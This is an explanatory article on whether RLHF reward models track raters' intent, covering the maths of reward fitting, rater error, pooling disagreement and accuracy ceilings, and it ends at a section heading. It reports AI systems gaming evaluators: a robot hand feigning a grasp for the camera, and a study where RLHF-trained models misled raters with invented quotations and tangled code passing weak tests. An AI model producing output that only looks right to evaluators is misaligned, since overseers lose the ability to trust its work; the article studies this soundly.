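# Do RLHF reward models track what their human raters want? What the audits have found

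## How a reward model is made, and what tracking intent means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but developers cannot write down a formula for it. To train a chatbot this way, people first read two answers to the same request and record which is better. Next, a neural network called the reward model learns from many of these records to score any answer. The chatbot's language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

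Raters are the people who compare answers, and a label is one recorded choice. The policy is the language model being trained; the term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. Raters see only a small fraction of the answers the policy writes during training, and the reward model scores the rest, so it matters a great deal whether its scores follow the raters' intent. Intent here means what the raters, and the people who wrote their instructions, want from the finished chatbot, rather than the choices the raters recorded.

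*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, using simulated robots and Atari games. Raters watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The team asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. Each choice took three to five seconds on average, and a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, made in under an hour. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

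### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model that has already learned to follow instructions, adding a final layer that outputs a single number. The labels contain no numbers, however, only choices, so the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in the 1950s for paired comparisons:

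P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, in its standard form. For each label it is

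loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training lowers the average over all labels. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 69% of the time. If the rater did pick A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater picked B, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and the correction to the scores is more than twice as strong.

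The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 5 to both leaves every prediction unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy in the training described below. A score therefore means nothing on its own. If an answer about tax law scores 3 and a poem scores 1, we can't conclude that the reward model favors the tax answer, because no rater ever compared the two. To find out what a reward model rewards, researchers have to compare answers to the same prompt. Many studies in this field use matched pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ, as nearly as possible, in a single feature.

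The size of the gap reflects how often raters choose A over B, not how much better they thought A was. The plain formula also makes no allowance for accidental choices, so as the gap grows, the predicted chance of the "wrong" choice shrinks towards zero. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people make mistakes at some constant rate even on obvious pairs. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which limits the predicted chance of either choice to 95%.

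### From scores to a trained chatbot

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the policy unchanged. A developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. As N grows, the reward model and its mistakes have more influence on what users see. Suppose one answer in a hundred contains a trick, and the reward model scores answers with the trick above all others. The trick appears 1% of the time with a single draw and about 63% of the time with best-of-100, because the chance that all hundred draws avoid it is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

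Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If the policy chases the score alone, it often ends up producing nonsense that happens to score well, as Casper and colleagues note from early experiments. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting point. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the training objective becomes

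average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from its starting point. For any one answer, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become, so an answer that is now ten times as likely as before has a penalty of 2.3β. Rafailov and colleagues say this KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

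The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best policy is

policy(answer) ∝ starting policy(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

The worked case shows how much β matters. Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equally often. With β = 1, the odds become e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1 in favour of A, the same 69–31 split that the reward model predicts among raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become e^8, or nearly 3,000 to 1, so a modest majority among raters becomes near certainty in the policy. At the same β, an answer that the starting policy gives once in a thousand times, but that the reward model scores 0.8 above all the others, ends up with a probability of about 75%. If that high score was a mistake, the chatbot now makes the mistake most of the time. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but they move towards it, and the score can keep rising after real quality has started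 to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues also inverted the formula to calculate the reward for which a given policy is optimal. That reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which each answer's probability has changed, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Their method, direct preference optimisation, uses this result to train the policy directly from the labels, without a separate reward model. It still relies on the same labels and Bradley-Terry rule without testing either, so most of the doubts about reward models apply to it too.

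### Rubrics and automatic checks

In 2026, a reward model trained on comparisons is often one of several sources of reward. When a computer can check the result, as with arithmetic or code that must pass tests, developers tend to reward the result directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such checks as cheaper and less subjective. When no program can check the work, developers increasingly use rubric graders, language models that score an answer against written criteria. According to the survey, the case for these graders is strongest when a task calls for partial credit, or when safety or the quality of an explanation matters.

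Each kind of reward has a drawback. Reward models trained on preferences apply to almost any task, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that they need preference data and can be opaque. Rubrics are easier to read, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes them as strongly dependent on the quality of the grader. Even a perfect check on a mathematical answer doesn't determine how much to reward style or brevity.

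*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, describes a mixture of reward sources. Its developers used rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a rubric grader for research reports. For tasks without a checkable answer, they trained a reward model on pairs of answers with the usual logistic loss. This reward model writes out its reasoning, then gives its confidence that an answer is better than a fixed reference answer. The developers also added hand-written rules that penalize length and give zero reward for invented citations or overconfident claims. These rules suggest that they did not trust the learned score alone to penalize those faults.

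According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek has dropped conventional reward models, which output only a number, and now has the policy network itself judge answers using rubrics. People still supply a small set of annotations, from which the judge generalises. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* still lists human-preference data among that model's post-training material. With a rubric, intent enters the process as written criteria, but a grader can still misread the criteria or reward an answer that only appears to meet them.

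### Four premises

"The reward model tracks intent" can pass for a single claim about a network. It is better to treat it as the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. Raters' choices express what they want.
2. Pooling the choices of many raters preserves what they want.
3. The reward model learns the reasons for the choices, and not features that merely accompany them.
4. What holds on the sampled comparisons still holds on the answers that training produces.

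If all four hold, developers can train a policy against the scores with some confidence. Each is a matter of degree, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, a reward model may reproduce every label even though the labels are bad.

The best-known case of raters' choices failing to express what they want comes from the first months of the method. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot trained to grasp an object. The robot learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The raters saw the scene from a single angle and could not tell the difference. The reward model could have predicted their choices accurately and still produced this result, because the raters honestly chose the clips that looked like grasping. More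 labels from that camera angle would have reinforced the behavior. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a blog post accompanying a paper on the problem, warns more generally that if a system can do bad things that look better to evaluators than they are, RLHF can give it an incentive to do them.

"Intent" can also mean either the company's intent or the raters'. The company writes instructions, and raters apply them with their own tastes and habits. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask whether professional raters follow the instructions or their own values. When the instructions conflict with the raters' values, a reward model cannot track both.

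Pooling creates another problem, because comparisons record which behaviour won but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values behaviour A at 1, but values behaviour B at 10 in the 40% of cases where they notice its merit and at 0 in the other 60%. The evaluator values B at 4 on average, yet A wins six comparisons out of ten, and a Bradley-Terry fit places A about 0.4 above B. Ten attentive people would produce the same split of labels if six mildly preferred A and four strongly preferred B. Most reward models treat this disagreement as noise around a single shared preference, so the majority's preference wins.

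Even when the labels are sound and combined well, many different scoring rules can fit the same data. For example, if confident answers in the training set are also more often correct, a network can predict the labels from how confident an answer sounds. To counter this, *Step 3.5 Flash* adds a second verifier that lowers the reward model's own training reward whenever the model reaches the right choice by flawed reasoning. In a trial of 200 training steps, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark used. The trial was short, but it suggests that right choices made for the wrong reasons were common enough to affect results.

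The last premise concerns change over time, because raters judge answers from the policy as it stands when developers collect the labels, and training then alters that policy. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the comparisons come from the beginning of training. In the game of Pong, the resulting reward model penalized losing points but sometimes failed to reward scoring them. In those cases, the trained agent played very long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots. Early in training, when the agent was losing most points, a reward for not losing them would have looked adequate. They concluded that human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

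Casper and colleagues classified 13 of 23 problems with RLHF as tractable, meaning that improved methods within RLHF could address them, and the other ten as fundamental, meaning that only a method that is no longer RLHF could overcome them. The tractable problems include careless raters, unrepresentative raters and biased data collection. The fundamental problems include at least one for each of the four premises: people can be misled, one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, a reward model can learn the wrong thing from correct labels, and hard training exploits any imperfect reward.

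The paper calls the line between the groups soft. It classes learning the wrong thing from correct labels as fundamental because no finite sample can represent every possible answer, but it also says that better sampling can and should reduce the problem. "Fundamental" here means that a problem will not disappear. The label doesn't indicate how large the problem is, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to rely on a reward model.

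They file cases like the robot hand under limits on what raters can observe, which is a tractable problem because developers could in principle show raters everything the policy has access to. But the raters were also misled, which is on the list of fundamental problems, so the line between the two is hard to draw. The white lines worked because somebody had noticed the trick and because depth has a simple visual cue. There is no obvious equivalent cue for a false step in a long legal analysis.

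### Telling the faults apart

Different failures can produce the same bad behaviour. For example, a chatbot trained with RLHF might fill its medical answers with references to studies that do not exist.

One possibility is rater error, meaning that the raters took references as a sign of quality and did not look them up. In that case, the labels were wrong by the raters' own standards, and the reward model learned them accurately.

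Or perhaps the raters checked every reference and chose the more accurate answer each time. Accurate answers in the sample also tended to have more references, so the number of references predicted the raters' choices nearly as well as accuracy did. In this case the labels were right, but the reward model learned to score answers by their number of references, which was only a correlate of accuracy.

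Or the reward model gave sensible scores to the sampled answers, which had few references, most of them real. Training then pushed the policy towards answers unlike any the raters had seen, each with thirty invented references, and the score kept rising while the answers got worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Each problem requires a different test. An investigator can find rater error by having someone with time and expertise repeat the raters' comparisons and check the facts. Testing the reward model against the original labels would not reveal these errors, because its scores agree with those labels. To detect a learned correlate, the investigator can score the same answer with and without its references, or with a real reference replaced by an invented one. Over-optimisation only appears over the course of training, as the reward model's scores diverge from a trusted measure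 of quality, or reference reward.

The remedies also differ. More labels from the same hurried raters would entrench their error. If the reward model has learned a correlate of accuracy, such as references, new labels help if they include accurate answers without references and inaccurate answers with them. The remedies for over-optimisation are new labels on the answers the policy has started to produce, a stronger KL penalty, or stopping training sooner. In practice, one fault can also lead to another, because over-optimisation requires a flaw for the policy to exploit, and a rater error or a correlate that made little difference in the original sample is enough.

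### What an audit adds

From here on, "audit" means a test run on the reward model itself to find out what it rewards. The auditor chooses answers, has the model score them, and compares the scores with what the raters and their instructors wanted. Two other tests are more common and look similar, but they measure different things.

An accuracy benchmark measures how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred, usually on comparisons held out of training. In the literature up to 2023, reported agreement ranged from roughly 60% to 75%. The benchmark treats the labels as correct, so it cannot detect rater error. It can also fail to show that the model has learned a correlate of what raters wanted. In the medical example, a network that counts references would do well on held-out comparisons because accuracy and references go together there, as they did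 in training. Lambert and colleagues add that a single accuracy figure is unlikely to reveal conflicts that arise from combining data from many people and contexts.

Testing the finished chatbot has the advantage of examining behaviour that users will meet, but the reward model is only one of many influences on that behaviour. Casper and colleagues point out that the outcome also depends on the learning algorithm, the network's architecture and the computing power used, and that a chatbot may inherit faults from its original training on internet text. If the test also relies on human approval, the new raters may be fooled by the same things that fooled the raters in training. A good result is also only limited reassurance, because a particular training run may not have exposed a flaw in the reward model. That flaw could matter later, since a company may reuse the reward model to train its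 next system, as Lambert and colleagues note.

Their paper was an early call for this kind of scrutiny. In 2023, finished chatbots were tested heavily, sometimes at public events where volunteers tried to break them, but reward models, through which developers put values into the system, had rarely been released or rigorously evaluated. According to the paper, a reward model was considered good if the chatbot trained on it turned out well. Lambert and colleagues proposed more direct tests. Evaluators could build controlled examples for separate abilities such as reasoning and factual accuracy. They could also check that scores stay steady when an answer is reworded without changing its meaning, compare the scores of potentially harmful and neutral texts, and search for strings of text with unexpectedly high or low scores, which a policy might later exploit.

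Access remains an obstacle to auditing, because outsiders can question a closed chatbot but can't obtain scores from a private reward model. Casper and colleagues therefore listed what developers should disclose, to the public or at least to auditors in confidence. The list includes how the company selected and trained its raters, what kind of feedback they gave, which loss function it used, how it modelled disagreement among raters, and what its own tests of the reward model found, including deliberate attempts to make it fail. Auditors need the information about people and procedures because scores alone can show that a reward model favours answers with references, but not whether the raters wanted references or merely clicked as if they did.

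## Whether raters' choices express what they want

Researchers can test the first two premises without a reward model. They can test whether raters' choices express what the raters want by showing them answers whose quality is already known. They can test whether pooling those choices preserves what raters want by working out mathematically what the fitting rule does when raters disagree.

### The errors raters notice

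Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained, including factual mistakes, refusals of reasonable requests, and "inconsistency" (misreporting something in the request). A different group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less.

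The raters may not have cared much about accuracy, or they may not have seen the mistakes. A second experiment suggests that they didn't see them. The researchers instructed the language models to write cautiously, assertively, in simple words or in technical language, and didn't show the raters these instructions. They then carefully checked 300 of the examples themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

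| Manner of writing | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, yet the crowdworkers reported errors in them less than a third as often. Length probably explains part of the difference in true errors, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. Complexity had little effect on what the crowdworkers reported, although the authors found fewer errors in the technical answers than in the simple ones.

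The instructions told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so the researchers clearly wanted accuracy. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different request, raters scored it below the answer beside it more than 97% of the time, so they weren't clicking at random. But they also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first form an overall impression, which then influences how they judge each error.

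The authors admit they were not neutral judges, and their raters scored answers on a scale instead of choosing between two. Assertiveness and overall quality scores rose together, with a correlation of 0.68, but the study could not establish which caused the other. Still, the authors' strictness alone is an unlikely explanation for a gap this wide, because it would not make the crowdworkers report fewer errors as the true number rose.

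One easy change to the task did help a little. Crowdworkers who went through the list of errors before scoring the output overall gave scores that followed those errors more closely. A checklist can remind raters that accuracy counts, but it can't correct for mistakes they fail to spot.

### Answers trained to win approval

Training can make this weakness worse, because a policy earns reward for whatever raters tend to approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a language model was given a passage, a question and two answers, and had to pick one answer and argue for it. In the programming task, it had to write a program that passed a set of tests, 34 on average.

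The team hired 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per question. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too long to read properly in that time. On the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program, and could write their own tests and run the code. Raters in both groups earned more for correct verdicts. They judged the model's answers to 250 questions on each task, from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced which answer.

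For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it watched how raters worked in a pilot. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This substitute agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

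| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

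Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the result there. Raters didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, 71% to 90% of raters made more errors than before.

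Wen and colleagues read the answers to see how training had changed them. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option and then ended up defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics looked relevant. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters resorted to running tests. One wrong program passed every test the rater wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

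A further run rewarded the model only for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed every test. On a sample of 160 questions, correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted grew far less than before. Because only the reward changed, reinforcement learning itself did not make the model so misleading. The likely cause is the gap between what looks right to a rater and what is right. This inference is firmer for programming than for the reading task, where the reward did not depend on the argument the model gave for its option. Raters found many of these arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

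The main experiment had serious flaws. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined its code and described them in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post in the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference. During training on the reading task, the reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. The policy received a passage cut so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could teach the policy little except persuasion. In the programming task, the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

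They fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. With full passages, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Full passages account for most of the gain. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information by design, since real raters can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice and had not mentioned that the passages were cut.

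Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism makes it doubtful that normal training would produce effects as large as those in the table, but it doesn't change the raters' verdicts on the answers they saw. Even before reinforcement learning, raters accepted 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers in the comparison and about 30% of the wrong programs. These starting figures matter more for the first premise, because developers collect their first labels on answers from models that haven't yet been trained on a reward.

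### Experts, tools and AI assistance

Hosking and colleagues recommend a selected pool of trained and well-motivated raters, but there is little evidence that this would be enough. The experts they compared with crowdworkers were themselves, and they knew what they were looking for. The raters in the study by Wen and colleagues were experienced, had passed a screening round and had a financial incentive to be accurate, yet they still did badly. Time may matter more than expertise. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. That is expensive, and a company that needs tens of thousands of comparisons will be tempted to give its raters less time.

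Better tools are another possibility, although the crowdworkers already had search engines and the programmers could already run the code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several versions of a more ambitious tool, an AI assistant that checks the facts and shows the rater what it found. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw its verdict, or its evidence together with its reasoning, did worse than raters with no help. Displaying the assistant's confidence did not remove the problem. Raters who saw only search results, or a debate between two sides, did no worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong, but they did no better when it was right, and may have ignored the material. No version brought raters to full accuracy, even on the cases that the assistant judged correctly.

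Whether such help improves the labels overall therefore depends on how often the assistant errs and whether it makes the same mistakes as the raters. If it accepts the same confident falsehoods, it will only make raters surer of their mistakes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation may always defer to it, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater. It also describes an alternative in which people and AI systems label answers separately and the developer combines the labels. The raters then can't defer to the AI's labels because they don't see them, but the developer has to decide which label to trust when the two disagree.

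### What pooling does to disagreement

Even if every rater always picks the answer that is better for them, pooling their choices can still go wrong. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. They prove that a Bradley-Terry score fitted to labels with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over the other answers.

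This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until the total wins the formula predicts for it against all its rivals equal its actual wins. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must get the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a network flexible enough to give any answer any score, and real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly.

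The paper's example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a form of federal aid for students from low-income families. The figures below are invented to show the calculation. Benefits are in arbitrary units, and 80% of the raters are well off.

| Answer | Benefit to well-off students | Benefit to low-income students | Average benefit | Borda count | Fitted score |
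|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay advice | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Interview tips | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pell Grant information | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Essay advice beats interview tips every time and grant information 80% of the time, so its Borda count, the average of those win rates, is 0.9. Only the low-income raters choose grant information, so it beats each of the other answers 20% of the time. Its Borda count is therefore 0.2, the lowest of the three, even though it has the highest average benefit. If the starting policy gives all three answers equally often and β is 1, the best policy under the formula in the previous section gives essay advice about 82% of the time and grant information about 6%.

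More labels would not help, because comparisons don't record how large the benefit is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone.

The Borda count also depends on which other answers happen to be in the sample. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, and A may also have the highest average benefit. But A has a Borda count of 0.6 and B has 0.7, because B wins every comparison with C. Without C in the sample, A would come first. So a developer can change which answer wins by adding a poor one that nobody would choose. Raters could also change the winner by misreporting what they prefer. If the 60% pretended to like C better than B, B's count would drop to 0.4 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues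 point out this incentive, which is well known in voting theory.

The pooled ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit if disagreement works like random noise of the same kind for every answer. The two rankings can differ when some answers divide people much more than others. Average benefit is also a debatable target, because a small group with extreme preferences can dominate an average. Siththaranjan and colleagues say that catering to such a group could be dangerous.

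Estimates of the loss depend on how people choose. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as "distortion", the best achievable average benefit divided by the trained policy's average benefit. In the college example, a policy that always gave essay advice would have a distortion of 4.8 / 3.0, or 1.6. The paper assumes that people choose with some randomness, so a rater who barely cares will waver between two answers, while one who cares a lot will be consistent. How often raters choose an answer then gives some information about how strongly they prefer it. Under this assumption, the worst-case distortion is much lower. The argument has continued since, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a paper by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

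Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data. They used comparisons published by Anthropic, an AI company, in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and the other half which was more harmless. They fitted one reward model to each half and one to both together, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model fitted to helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4% of the jailbreaks, the one fitted to harmlessness for 3.7%, and the combined one for 25.1%. The hidden context here was the instruction the rater had followed, which the labels used to fit the combined model did not show.

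If the developer has recorded who labelled what, and under which instructions, the obvious remedy is to keep separate scores. The harmlessness reward model resisted jailbreaks far better than the combined model, and the helpfulness reward model better predicted which harmless answers people found helpful (72.6%, against 68.2% for the combined model). With separate scores for groups of people, a chatbot could also give the grant information only to low-income students, if it knew who it was talking to. If everyone has to receive the same answer, someone must still decide how much weight each group gets, and comparisons within each group don't determine that.

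When nobody has recorded the context, a reward model can instead predict a spread of possible scores for each answer, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call distributional preference learning. A wide spread suggests that raters were judging by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while helpfulness accuracy fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking by the average did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from using the low end. This method suits harmful requests, where an objection from one side should count heavily. It would not help in the college example, because the low end of the spread for grant information reflects the well-off majority's lack of interest.

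### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual labels behind two public datasets to examine whether disagreement between raters is noise. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent, they found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, raters on both sides had clear preferences.

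Three of the researchers then classified a sample of the disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Format, literary taste and the level of technical detail also came up often. In about a fifth of cases the request was ambiguous and each answer addressed a reasonable reading of it. For example, when told to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one chatbot described itself as a database, and another displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Errors in an answer, which some raters may have missed, contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most disagreements therefore look like differences in what people want, which a careful second reading would not remove. These disagreements also limit how accurately any single score can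 predict individual choices.

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether reward models' scores reflect the disagreement. An ideal model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided and very different scores when they agree. The researchers measured how well the gap in scores separates divided pairs from agreed ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models, including two large ones that were among the best available at the time, scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. Training on every rater's label, instead of the usual majority choice, did not help. Language models used as judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, they named a winner in 74% of the divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

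Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better, at 0.58 to 0.65 in the versions that Zhang and colleagues designed. Most of them also predicted the raters' choices about as well as ordinary reward models. But a developer who used them to find divisive answers would still miss many and wrongly flag many others.

### Strain on raters

Disagreement between raters shows up in the labels, but a shift that affects many raters in the same direction might not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that prolonged stress could cause such a shift. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, first circulated in July 2026 and revised in September, they propose that raters who spend long periods with distressing material, under pressure and with little support, may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

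The paper presents a model and a plan for an audit, and reports no finding that strain has changed anyone's labels. The evidence on working conditions comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material. According to the paper, little is known about workers who compare chatbot answers.

In the model, if a fraction f of the labels comes from raters under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, the pooled preference for that answer rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a rise of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted gap in scores is about 0.12. Training can magnify this small gap. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values of f and δ for illustration, and nobody has measured either.

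Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift. Shared conditions would also make the labels less informative than the same number of independent labels. For example, if raters work in groups of 200 and we assume a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a group, a workforce of 1,000 provides about as much information as 48 independent raters.

The most direct of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing content, but only companies and their contractors hold the records needed to check it. Outsiders could use the proposed audit of finished chatbots, which compares their replies to 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions. A planned pilot on three successive training stages of one open model would test whether the audit's measures of emotional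 style are reliable. Even a clear result would not show that strain was the cause, since a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose. Researchers would need the raters' records or a controlled experiment to show that. Held-out labels from the same strained raters would not reveal the shift in preference either.

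## How often reward models agree with raters, and what that predicts

A reward model learns to predict raters' choices, which are an imperfect record of what raters want. Developers usually judge the model first by its held-out accuracy, which is how often it agrees with raters on comparisons kept out of training (guessing would score 50%).

The accuracies of 60% to 75% reported up to 2023 were hard to improve. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of both the number of comparisons and the size of the network. Each doubling of the data therefore added about the same number of percentage points but needed twice as many new labels as the doubling before it.

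Later figures are no higher. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, who chose between answers from 20 leading chatbots. Excluding ties, the best reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and a panel of language models acting as judges agreed with 68.6%. The team deliberately picked strong chatbots that had already been through RLHF, so many of the comparisons were close, and the results don't mean that reward models had got worse.

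### The ceiling that rater noise sets

No reward model can reach 100% if the raters disagree with each other. Suppose that for every comparison there is one answer that most raters would choose, and that each rater independently picks it with probability q. Two raters agree if both pick the majority answer or both pick the other one:

chance that two raters agree = q² + (1 − q)²

If two raters agree on 73% of comparisons, each rater picks the majority answer about 84% of the time. Even a perfect reward model, one that always gives the majority answer the higher score, would then match a single rater's label only about 84% of the time.

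A measured accuracy of 72% looks better against that ceiling. If a rater gives the majority answer with probability q, a reward model favours that answer with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated, the model matches the rater's label with probability aq + (1 − a)(1 − q). With q at 0.84, a measured 72% means that the reward model favours the majority answer about 82% of the time.

The calculation assumes that q is the same for every comparison, which gives the highest possible ceiling. At the other extreme, all raters might agree on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 54%. Two raters would still agree 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), but a perfect reward model would also score only 73%, because it could do no better than chance on the even splits. Any other mixture of easy and hard comparisons gives a ceiling between 73% and the figure for constant q. Real disagreement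 is uneven, because some requests are ambiguous and some answers divide people by taste, so the true ceiling is probably well inside that range.

A developer who measured 90% on labels like these should suspect that test comparisons had leaked into the training data.

### What one reward model learned from 160,800 comparisons

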